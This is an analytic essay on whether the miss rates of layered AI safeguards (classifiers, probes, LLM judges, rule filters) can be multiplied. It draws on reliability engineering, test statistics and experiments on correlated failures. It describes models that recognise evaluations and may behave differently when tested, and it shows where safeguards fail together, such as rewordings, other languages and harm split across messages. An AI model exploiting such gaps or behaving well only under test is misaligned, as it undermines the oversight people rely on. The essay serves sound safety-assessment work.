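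*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured how many attacks a cascade can miss, in a system that sorts attacks on websites from ordinary traffic. When a fast language model called Jev checked all the traffic, it flagged 99% of attempts to reach files outside the permitted folders. In the cascades, a cheaper first stage forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic to Jev. Detection fell to 79% and 19% with two first stages that had not seen this type of attack in training. It stayed at 97% with a first stage that had been trained on no attacks and looked only for unusual requests. But on a set of recent exploits, that cascade caught 73%, against 98% for Jev alone. It did worst on attacks that bypass a login, catching 29%, because its first stage scored most of them as perfectly normal and did not forward them to Jev.

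These figures come from website security, and a chatbot's cascade could do better or worse. Running Jev on every request to a service that gets 10 million a day would cost about $93,000 a year, so for some developers the saving would hardly justify the lost detection.

Some cascades mix the two gates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one whose first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Only uncertain cases, whose probe scores fall between two thresholds, go to a language model, which takes more compute to run. Suppose that, of all harmful requests, the probe clears 4% and passes 30% to the language model, which misses a tenth of them. The system then misses 4% + 3%, or 7%. The separate miss rates of the probe and the language model are not enough to calculate this figure, because it also depends on where the thresholds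 are set.

### The case for layering

When every safeguard can block a request by itself, adding another cannot raise the joint miss rate, provided it doesn't weaken the existing ones. The gain can be large even if the safeguards are far from independent. Suppose the first misses 10% of harmful requests, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, and the third misses 25% of what both missed. The joint miss rate is 0.5%, which is ten times the product of the separate miss rates but a tenth of the best single safeguard's miss rate. Building one classifier that misses only 0.5% might be much harder than building three mediocre ones that fail in somewhat different ways.

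*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) provides evidence of such differences. It tested a probe together with a separate classifier that reads a chatbot's conversations. Attacks succeeded much less often against the combination than against either one alone. Both were trained on the same kind of data, but the probe seemed to pick up signals that the other classifier did not use. That supports combining them, though it doesn't show that their failures are independent.

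Layers also help when a safeguard breaks without anyone noticing. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer calls this a hidden failure. For example, a spare tyre can go flat long before the driver needs it. If the chatbot's request classifier stopped working unnoticed, the joint miss rate would rise from 0.05% to 0.5%, assuming the safeguards fail independently. If the classifier were the only safeguard, every harmful request would get through.

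### Four premises behind a multiplied figure

The case for layering supports using several safeguards, but it doesn't by itself justify telling the public that their joint miss rate is 0.05%. That figure depends on four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. The measured rates hold in use, and not only for the requests that testers tried. Stamatelatos and colleagues rank sources of failure data, with records of the same part on actual missions at the top and test results lower down. Before a release, a developer has mostly test results.

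2. The failures are independent, or the analyst has modelled their dependence. Engineers have common-cause models for this purpose, since shared causes can matter more than random failures of separate parts. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence.

3. Nobody is searching for the failures. A valve sticks at the same rate whether or not anyone wants it to. A criminal who finds a wording that gets past all three safeguards can use it again, and for that person the joint miss rate is then close to 100%.

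4. The tree is complete and correctly built. Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for a tree to be complete in a mathematical sense, and they asked analysts to show that anything missing was small. That may be harder for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that the classical method fits AI systems poorly because it assumes that people can identify most failures in advance. NASA's ground rules even suggest leaving out unforeseen human actions, because the possibilities are almost unlimited, yet much of what people do with a chatbot is of this kind. Building the tree correctly means choosing the right gates, as the cascades show. It also means turning matters of degree into yes-or-no events, although a chatbot's answer may be only partly useful to a criminal. Stamatelatos and colleagues offer one check on the result.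 They call a top-event probability of one in a billion or less "fictitious", because it generally shows only that the analyst has not found the likelier ways for the harm to happen.

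## What a passed evaluation says about failure in use

In the hospital example, the chatbot's refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests. A developer would measure that rate on testers' requests and assume it holds for criminals' requests too. Engineers similarly use a valve's test results to predict its failures in a plant, but they have better grounds for doing so because valves and language models fail for different reasons.

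### Why software has a failure rate at all

When a valve wears out and sticks, engineers call the failure random. They can measure the rate of such failures by counting how many valves in a thousand stick each year. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start, as the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program that mishandles 29 February does so on every computer that runs it until somebody corrects the code. Engineers call this a systematic failure.

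Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that fault trees and other hardware methods do not suit AI because they start from the measured rate at which parts break. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, and measuring how often it happens doesn't help find that cause.

The usual reply is that a fixed program still receives varying inputs. Even Butler and Finelli, who were pessimistic about measuring software reliability, accepted that unpredictable inputs make a program's errors unpredictable. If users enter dates at random, a program that fails only on 29 February fails about once in 1,461 uses, because that date comes once in 1,461 days. With language models, the output can vary even when the input doesn't, because they normally choose each word partly at random. A model may therefore refuse a request once and answer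 it the next time.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that people speak loosely of a program's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. Suppose a chatbot fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests in English and 42% of those in other languages. If 80% of the testers' harmful requests are in English, they will measure a failure rate of 10%. In a country where only half of such requests are in English, the same model will have a failure rate of 22%.

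Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had one model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, as different users might. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer roughly once in a million attempts. For the worst rewording, which asked almost the same thing, the estimate was 19%.

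Some engineers still reject probabilities for design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) answer that these critics also want systems to have fewer accidents, and that nobody can compare how well methods achieve this without reasoning about probability. That seems right, but Khlaaf's second objection, that a general-purpose model has no defined operating conditions, is harder to answer. Regulators certify an aircraft design for particular conditions, and Khlaaf proposes assessing AI systems in the same way, one intended use at a time. A developer could then measure a miss rate for, say, an assistant that drafts letters for one hospital, but would have to guess what the inputs will be for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything.

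### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose the developer somehow knows the right mix of harmful requests, sends the model 3,000 of them, and gets no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 trials. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n, according to the tables for engineers in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

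The bound looks less reassuring next to the exposure, which for a popular model can reach a billion interactions in a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Average failures in a billion similar interactions, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

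The last column applies only to interactions like those in the test. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request, a billion conversations contain 100,000 of them, and a failure rate of 0.1% on those requests would produce about 100 harmful answers. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, because a test with no failures rules out high rates but cannot distinguish between low ones.

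Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in 1993. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without other reasons for confidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. If the same reasoning holds for trials, a model that has passed 3,000 has only a one-in-ten chance of passing the next 27,000. An observer with good reasons for confidence can expect more, but almost all of the extra confidence has to come from those reasons, not the test. A developer's track record adds little. Under the same kind of assumption, after ten successful products, the chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11 in 12.

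Butler and Finelli applied these limits to a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Developers can test language models much faster. At the price of Jev, the small model that sorted website traffic in the cascade experiments, 3 billion classifications would cost roughly $76,000. Long answers from a large model would cost far more, but computing costs are no longer the only obstacle. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and whatever decides which outputs count as failures. For language models, another language model usually makes that decision. If it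 wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a search for a one-in-a-million failure will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. If it overlooks a certain kind of harmful answer, the test can run indefinitely without counting any of those answers as failures.

The other obstacle is the choice of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must follow exactly the same distribution as in the test. They give the example of critical software with a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A special combination of inputs switches this mode on. A customer studies years of clean records, none of which include that combination, and installs the software somewhere that occasionally produces it. The software keeps failing there, even though the inputs match the records in every other respect.

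No chatbot could meet this condition literally, since its users never ask for quite the same things two months running. But it is possible to calculate how much a mismatch could matter. Let b be the bound from the test and q the share of inputs in use that are unlike any in the test. At worst, the model fails on all of the unfamiliar inputs, so

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q) × b + q

With b at 0.1% and q at 1%, the limit on the overall failure rate is about 1.1%, and unfamiliar inputs account for 1 percentage point of that. More testing on familiar inputs would hardly lower it. To show a failure rate below one in a million by testing alone, a developer would need to know that fewer than one input in a million will be of a new kind. The share of such inputs, q, is hard to limit because attackers deliberately look for them.

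Littlewood and Strigini never set a fixed numerical limit on what a developer can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, and they have complained that people credit them with one. The limit depends on the system, the testing budget and the other evidence available. It also depends on how long the system stays the same, because any change may introduce a new fault. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the model it was meant to replace, so a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next.

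### What a pass leaves out

A report that a model passed can leave out how low a failure rate the test supports. By the 3/n rule, where n is the number of trials, a model with zero failures in 100 trials has an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate, while one with zero in 100,000 has a bound of 0.003%. Both models pass. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 trials. Under the same rule, its misgrading rate could still have been as high as about 0.1%.

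Testers who take one answer to each request also learn little about what happens when people ask again. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained for safety. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it chose its words at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on the first test, but to 64% on the second. A 2% threshold on the first test would have passed both models without revealing this difference.

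An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. A rate of 0.1% can mean that every harmful request succeeds once in a thousand attempts, or that one harmful request in a thousand succeeds every time, which is more useful to a criminal.

Capability scores are even harder to convert into a probability of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish a claim about what a test measured from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it, and they expect an explicit theory to connect the two. Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly. To estimate the chance of an attack from that score, a developer would need to know how many people would try, whether the other 40% includes an essential step, and what else might stop them. If the score rises from 60% to 70%, the risk could stay the same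 or rise tenfold.

Bloomfield and Rushby have assessed critical systems for decades, and they think testing a model from the outside gives very low confidence. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they attribute this to "huge numbers of individually rare defects" in language models. Older software had the same problem to a lesser degree. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers will find few such faults, and removing one barely lowers the overall failure rate.

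### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer that can't test directly at the scale of public use might extrapolate from smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, 2025) presents a method for this. It estimates each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour, because a set of refusals gives nothing to extrapolate from. A request that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

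Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions

−log(−log Q(n)) rises in a straight line with log n

The researchers fit this line to the ten worst requests in a test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use. For example, they can test 1,000 requests and predict the worst of 100,000.

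A test of this method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was under two percentage points, presumably because most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time.

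In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which is quick but leaves out every other way of giving it. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because they had no way to check a longer forecast. A developer who tests 1,000 requests and expects a billion would have to forecast six orders of magnitude beyond the test. The method addresses the limited size of the test but not differences between test inputs and those in use, because it assumes that both come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt.

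In 2026, several groups improved the first step, which is to estimate how often a model fails on a given request. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing and covered any answer that an automated judge classified as harmful. Their estimates for 30% of their reworded requests also predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well.

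Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model, and amplify that reversal until failures become common. They then measure the failure rate and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct testing, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. Among the longer coding tasks, the worst underestimate was about eight times too low. On one of those tasks, two versions of importance sampling gave estimates about 60 and 80 times too low, because the original model's failures took forms that the altered model rarely produced. The results come from one small model writing short pieces of code.

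*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion by retraining a copy of the model to produce the rare event. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates from its smaller model were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Checking the estimates required events with known probabilities, such as whether particular words appear, and models far smaller than those in public use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered. It repeatedly stops the model's answers partway and generates more continuations of those that seem to be heading towards a failure.

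These methods can make a very small failure rate measurable for a known kind of failure on a known request, which would let a developer replace "no failures in 3,000 trials" with an estimate of the rate. But Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request can change its failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is a poor guide to the rate for another. The methods can also make a system look safer than it is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one approach that searches for inputs leading to a rare output often finds none for the rarest outputs, and so returns an estimate of zero.

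### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model treats a request in a test as it would treat the same request from a user. The most capable models can often tell when somebody is evaluating them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) warn that test results are no longer valid if such models behave differently in tests. A good result is harder to interpret when a model recognises the test, although recognising it does not prove that the model changed its behaviour.

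A larger test does not solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 then provide evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. The testers don't know which 300 those are. If the model recognises every trial as a test, they can't set any bound, however many trials they run.

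The error can also affect many evaluations at once. When a developer tests separately for deception, sabotage and help with cyberattacks, sampling error will make some of the risks look too low and others too high, and these errors partly cancel in the total. Evaluation awareness, by contrast, could make all of them look too low. A fault tree built on those results would underestimate every pathway that depends on the model's restraint, and nothing in the tree would reveal the error. Li and colleagues built their benchmark partly to measure how easily models can recognise each evaluation, which a developer could at least use to identify the least trustworthy results.

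METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened their results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

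METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. Public use avoids two weaknesses of testing, because the inputs are real and there is no test for the model to recognise. But it reveals only the failures that somebody notices, and the evidence arrives after the developer has decided to release the model.

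## Why safeguards that look separate fail together

Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates gives the wrong joint miss rate if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests, even when the chatbot's developer has measured each rate correctly. The developer might hope that the safeguards fail independently because different teams built them or because one came from an outside vendor. Software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s had the same hope for programs that separate teams wrote to do the same job. Their attempts to test it are still the best guide to whether the second premise, that failures are independent, holds.

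### What it means for failures to coincide

Server faults might take a request classifier offline 1% of the time, at moments unrelated to what users are asking. Those outages are independent of failures in the chatbot's refusal training.

Two safeguards' failures are conditionally independent if, for any given request, one failing doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Suppose a chatbot, which chooses its words partly at random, answers a particular request for attack code 30% of the time, and a classifier misses its answers 20% of the time. If these failures are independent for that request, both safeguards fail on it 6% of the time. Their failures may still be correlated across all requests, because a request that is hard for one safeguard may be hard for the other.

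Correlation measures how strongly failures go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two safeguards have miss rates p and q and their misses have correlation φ, then

P(both miss) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two language models check answers for harm and each misses 10% of the harmful ones, both miss the same 1% of harmful answers when the correlation between their misses, φ, is 0, and the same 5.5% when φ is 0.5. The correlation does not explain why they miss the same answers.

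In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail from one shared cause. In their engineering lectures *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide that cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to the root cause. Suppose a company trains two classifiers on the same collection of harmful requests, which contains none in Welsh. The lack of Welsh requests is the root cause, and the shared collection is the coupling factor. The company could add Welsh requests, or train the classifiers on different collections so that a gap in one collection no longer affects both classifiers.

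### A shared cause that defeats every safeguard

An analyst who knows of a shared cause, such as a power cut that would switch off both classifiers, can add it to the fault tree as a basic event. For the causes that nobody has listed, engineers most often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that takes out every safeguard at once, and the remaining failures are independent. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p,

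P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability p = 1%, and a shared cause accounts for a fraction β = 0.1 of each one's failures. The shared cause then contributes 0.1% and independent failures contribute 0.008%, so both safeguards fail together about 0.11% of the time. That is eleven times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their failure rates. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower the joint failure rate only to 0.10%, while multiplying would give 0.0001%. Adding more safeguards of this kind can never bring the rate below βp, which is 0.1% here.

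β is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a 37-question checklist for estimating it. The resulting β is between 0.5% and 5% for the computer that makes the decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and devices such as valves. In the example, raising β from 0.5% to 10% makes joint failure about seven times as likely. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem arbitrary. The ranges were also meant for industrial equipment, so a developer has no good reason to use them for classifiers.

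The model also assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard, when a real one might defeat only two out of three. But it is still a useful reminder to revise the estimate of joint failure after finding a flaw in one safeguard. When the NRC assesses a deficiency in one component that could also have affected its backups, it adjusts both that component's estimated failure probability and the estimated probability of common-cause failure. An AI developer could do the same. If a new wording gets past one classifier, the developer should raise the estimated miss rate for every classifier with similar training, as well as the estimated joint miss rate.

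### Hard cases

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing an event or a part. Eckhardt and Lee proved this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer.

Their argument carries over to safeguards. Imagine all the safeguards that competent teams might have built for a certain job, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss case x. Two teams work without any contact, so each product is a separate random draw from this population. On case x, both miss with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the cases that arise in use gives

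P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over cases and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. The second step is just the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average miss rate of a single safeguard, so E[θ]² is the figure that multiplication gives. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. In all other circumstances, safeguards from separate teams will on average fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

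The gap can be large. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to catch and 10% are hard.

| Requests | Share of the total | One safeguard misses | Two separately built safeguards both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 81% |
| All | 100% | 9.9% | 8.1% |

The joint miss rate is 8.1%, whereas multiplying the two safeguards' 9.9% miss rates would give about 1%. Once the first safeguard has missed a request, the chance that the request is hard rises from 10% to 91%, so the second safeguard misses 82% of what the first missed. The beta-factor model would need a β of about 0.8 to reproduce this result. A third safeguard of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 7.3%, and ten together still miss 3.5% of requests.

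Voting can do even worse. Three such safeguards deciding by majority miss 9.7% of harmful requests, and five miss slightly more than one does alone, because the majority usually gets the hard cases wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found that voting helps if no input makes more than half of the population of programs fail, though it helps less than it would if failures were independent. In one of their examples, programs failed on average twice in 10,000 runs, and no input made more than 10% of them fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures had been independent.

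These results are averages over everything that teams might have built, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Nobody can measure θ(x) directly, since that would take many separately built safeguards. As a more practical approach, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, suggest measuring failure rates separately for each class of cases. The earlier chatbot failed to refuse 2% of harmful requests in English and 42% in other languages. With 80% of requests in English, its overall failure rate was 10%. If a classifier had the same rates, multiplying the two overall rates would give a joint miss rate of 1%. Multiplying within each language group and then averaging by share of requests gives 3.6%. The true figure is probably higher, because some requests within each language are harder than others. Littlewood and colleagues therefore propose treating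 the result of this calculation as the lowest joint failure rate anyone may claim.

They point out that the same mathematics applies when two people make the same mistake or two rounds of testing miss the same fault. A second team of testers will add less assurance than its detection rate suggests if the faults the first team missed were the subtle ones.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

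*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

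Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 joint failures. The difference was roughly 100 standard deviations, so chance could not explain it.

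Even programs written at different sites failed together. One Virginia program and one Irvine program did so 325 times, where independence would have predicted about two. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. On a questionnaire, the students gave similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest.

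### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did several of his former students. They argued that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that 200 acceptance tests were inadequate, and that students working on a class project had not followed the rigorous process the method requires. Avizienis conjectured that this process would have eliminated most of the faults before the programs were accepted. A UCLA study of six programs had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

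In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson said that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures were independent. The distinction matters because many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs had practically the same design. They added that the students in their own experiment had done their own testing in addition to the acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments with published failure rates.

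This is one side's account of a bitter argument, and the critics were right that short student programs differ from airliner software. Knight and Leveson had already written that their result might not extend to other programs. The stronger answer to the critics came from a NASA experiment with 20 programs, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment used a development method close to the UCLA study's, had one of their critics on its team, and also found that failures were not independent.

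Redundancy still greatly reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and groups of three deciding by majority failed on 0.004%. In the NASA experiment, the rates were 0.6% and 0.02%. But if the programs had failed independently, Knight and Leveson's groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs. Anyone who assumed independence and multiplied would therefore have underestimated the groups' failure rate by a factor of about 40. Littlewood and colleagues add that the groups varied greatly, and that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

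### Safeguards that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population, so that the same cases tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If a developer deliberately builds two safeguards by different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

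P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, both safeguards fail on the same case less often than they would if they were independent.

For example, suppose half of harmful requests arrive in a single message and half are spread over several harmless-looking ones. Safeguard A checks each message closely but in isolation, and misses 1% of the first kind and 19% of the second. Safeguard B checks the whole conversation in less detail, and misses 19% of the first kind and 1% of the second. Each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, A and B both miss 0.19% of harmful requests, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. Under the same assumption, two separately built safeguards with A's miss rates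 would both miss 1.8%.

Real designs rarely complement each other so neatly. Littlewood and colleagues mention one experiment with a negative correlation, but they call it rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in practice. A developer can still benefit from mixing methods without one. If two methods are equally good on average, any difference in which cases are hard for them makes a mixed pair better, on average, than two products of the same method.

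The methods have to be reasonably good. If B is much worse than A, it may miss so many of A's hard cases that the developer would do better with a second product of A. The advantage is also less certain under majority voting, where a mixed group of three can do worse than three products of one method.

Two safeguards that work differently can still catch more harmful requests than many that work the same way. In the earlier example, ten safeguards of the same kind missed 3.5% of harmful requests. If the developer keeps just one of them and adds a cruder safeguard that works differently and misses 20% of easy and hard requests alike, the two together miss 9.9% × 20%, or about 2%. A developer who compared only individual miss rates would have rejected the new safeguard, because its rate is twice that of any of the ten, but it catches most of the hard requests.

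There is some sign that AI safeguards can fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that a rule filter and a language model missed dangerous actions almost independently, but pairs of language models did not.

Buying safeguards from different vendors therefore adds little diversity if the vendors train similar models on similar data. A developer who wants independence should ask what each safeguard examines, such as the user's words, the chatbot's internal activity or the action an agent is about to take, and which requests would be hard for all of them. The same applies to software that AI writes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program so cheap that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. But if one model writes every version, the versions come from one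 population, and at best they fail together as often as Eckhardt and Lee's result predicts.

Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used separately developed software in several airliners. Boeing decided against doing so for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. AI developers face a similar choice. Two safeguard teams that never talk may develop more varied methods, but neither will learn from the attacks the other has found.

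No design choice removes the need to test the safeguards together. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom. Suppose a developer has two safeguards that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 and wants to claim a joint miss rate of one in a million. By the 3/n rule, supporting that claim directly would take about 3 million harmful requests without a joint miss. A few thousand requests are enough to measure each safeguard alone, but getting from those separate rates to one in a million would depend entirely on assuming independence.

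## How often AI safeguards fail together in tests

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, but their programs still failed on the same inputs. Many AI safeguards are language models that developers train on much of the same text by similar methods, which is another reason to expect them to miss the same cases.

Yang measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail together. An agent can delete a company's database or publish a password with one command, so developers check each proposed action before it runs. Yang tested five safeguards on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. One was a rule filter that compares the text of the action with 174 hand-written patterns. The other four, called judges, were general-purpose language models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) asked whether the action is safe. Nobody adapted the dangerous actions to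 get past these safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

The rule filter missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, 1.4% of these actions would get past both, and in the test 1.3% did. A second judge also missed 10.5%. If the two judges' failures were independent, 1.1% would get past both, but 5.2% did.

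The first judge missed 59 dangerous actions. The rule filter missed 7 of those 59, or 12%, about its usual miss rate. The second judge missed 29 of the 59, or 49%, nearly five times its usual rate. A developer who multiplied the two judges' miss rates would have expected about 6 dangerous actions to get past both.

### How many safeguards a set is worth

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", where a layer is a safeguard. This is the number of equally good, independent safeguards that would produce the same joint miss rate:

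n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, g is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so n is about 1.3. The pair does the work of 1.3 independent judges. For the rule filter and the first judge, n is about 2.1, so multiplying gave nearly the right answer.

If two safeguards with equal miss rates always fail together, n is 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible n is somewhat above 1, because the better safeguard alone misses fewer actions than an average one. The table gives this minimum next to each result and counts an action as missed unless the safeguard blocked it.

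| Safeguards | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule filter and one judge (four pairs) | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule filter and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

By the same count, 19 dangerous actions got past all four judges, and between 7 and 14 got past both the rule filter and a given judge, depending on the judge. Only two got past all five safeguards, so the last result in the table is imprecise (95% interval 2.14 to 3.81).

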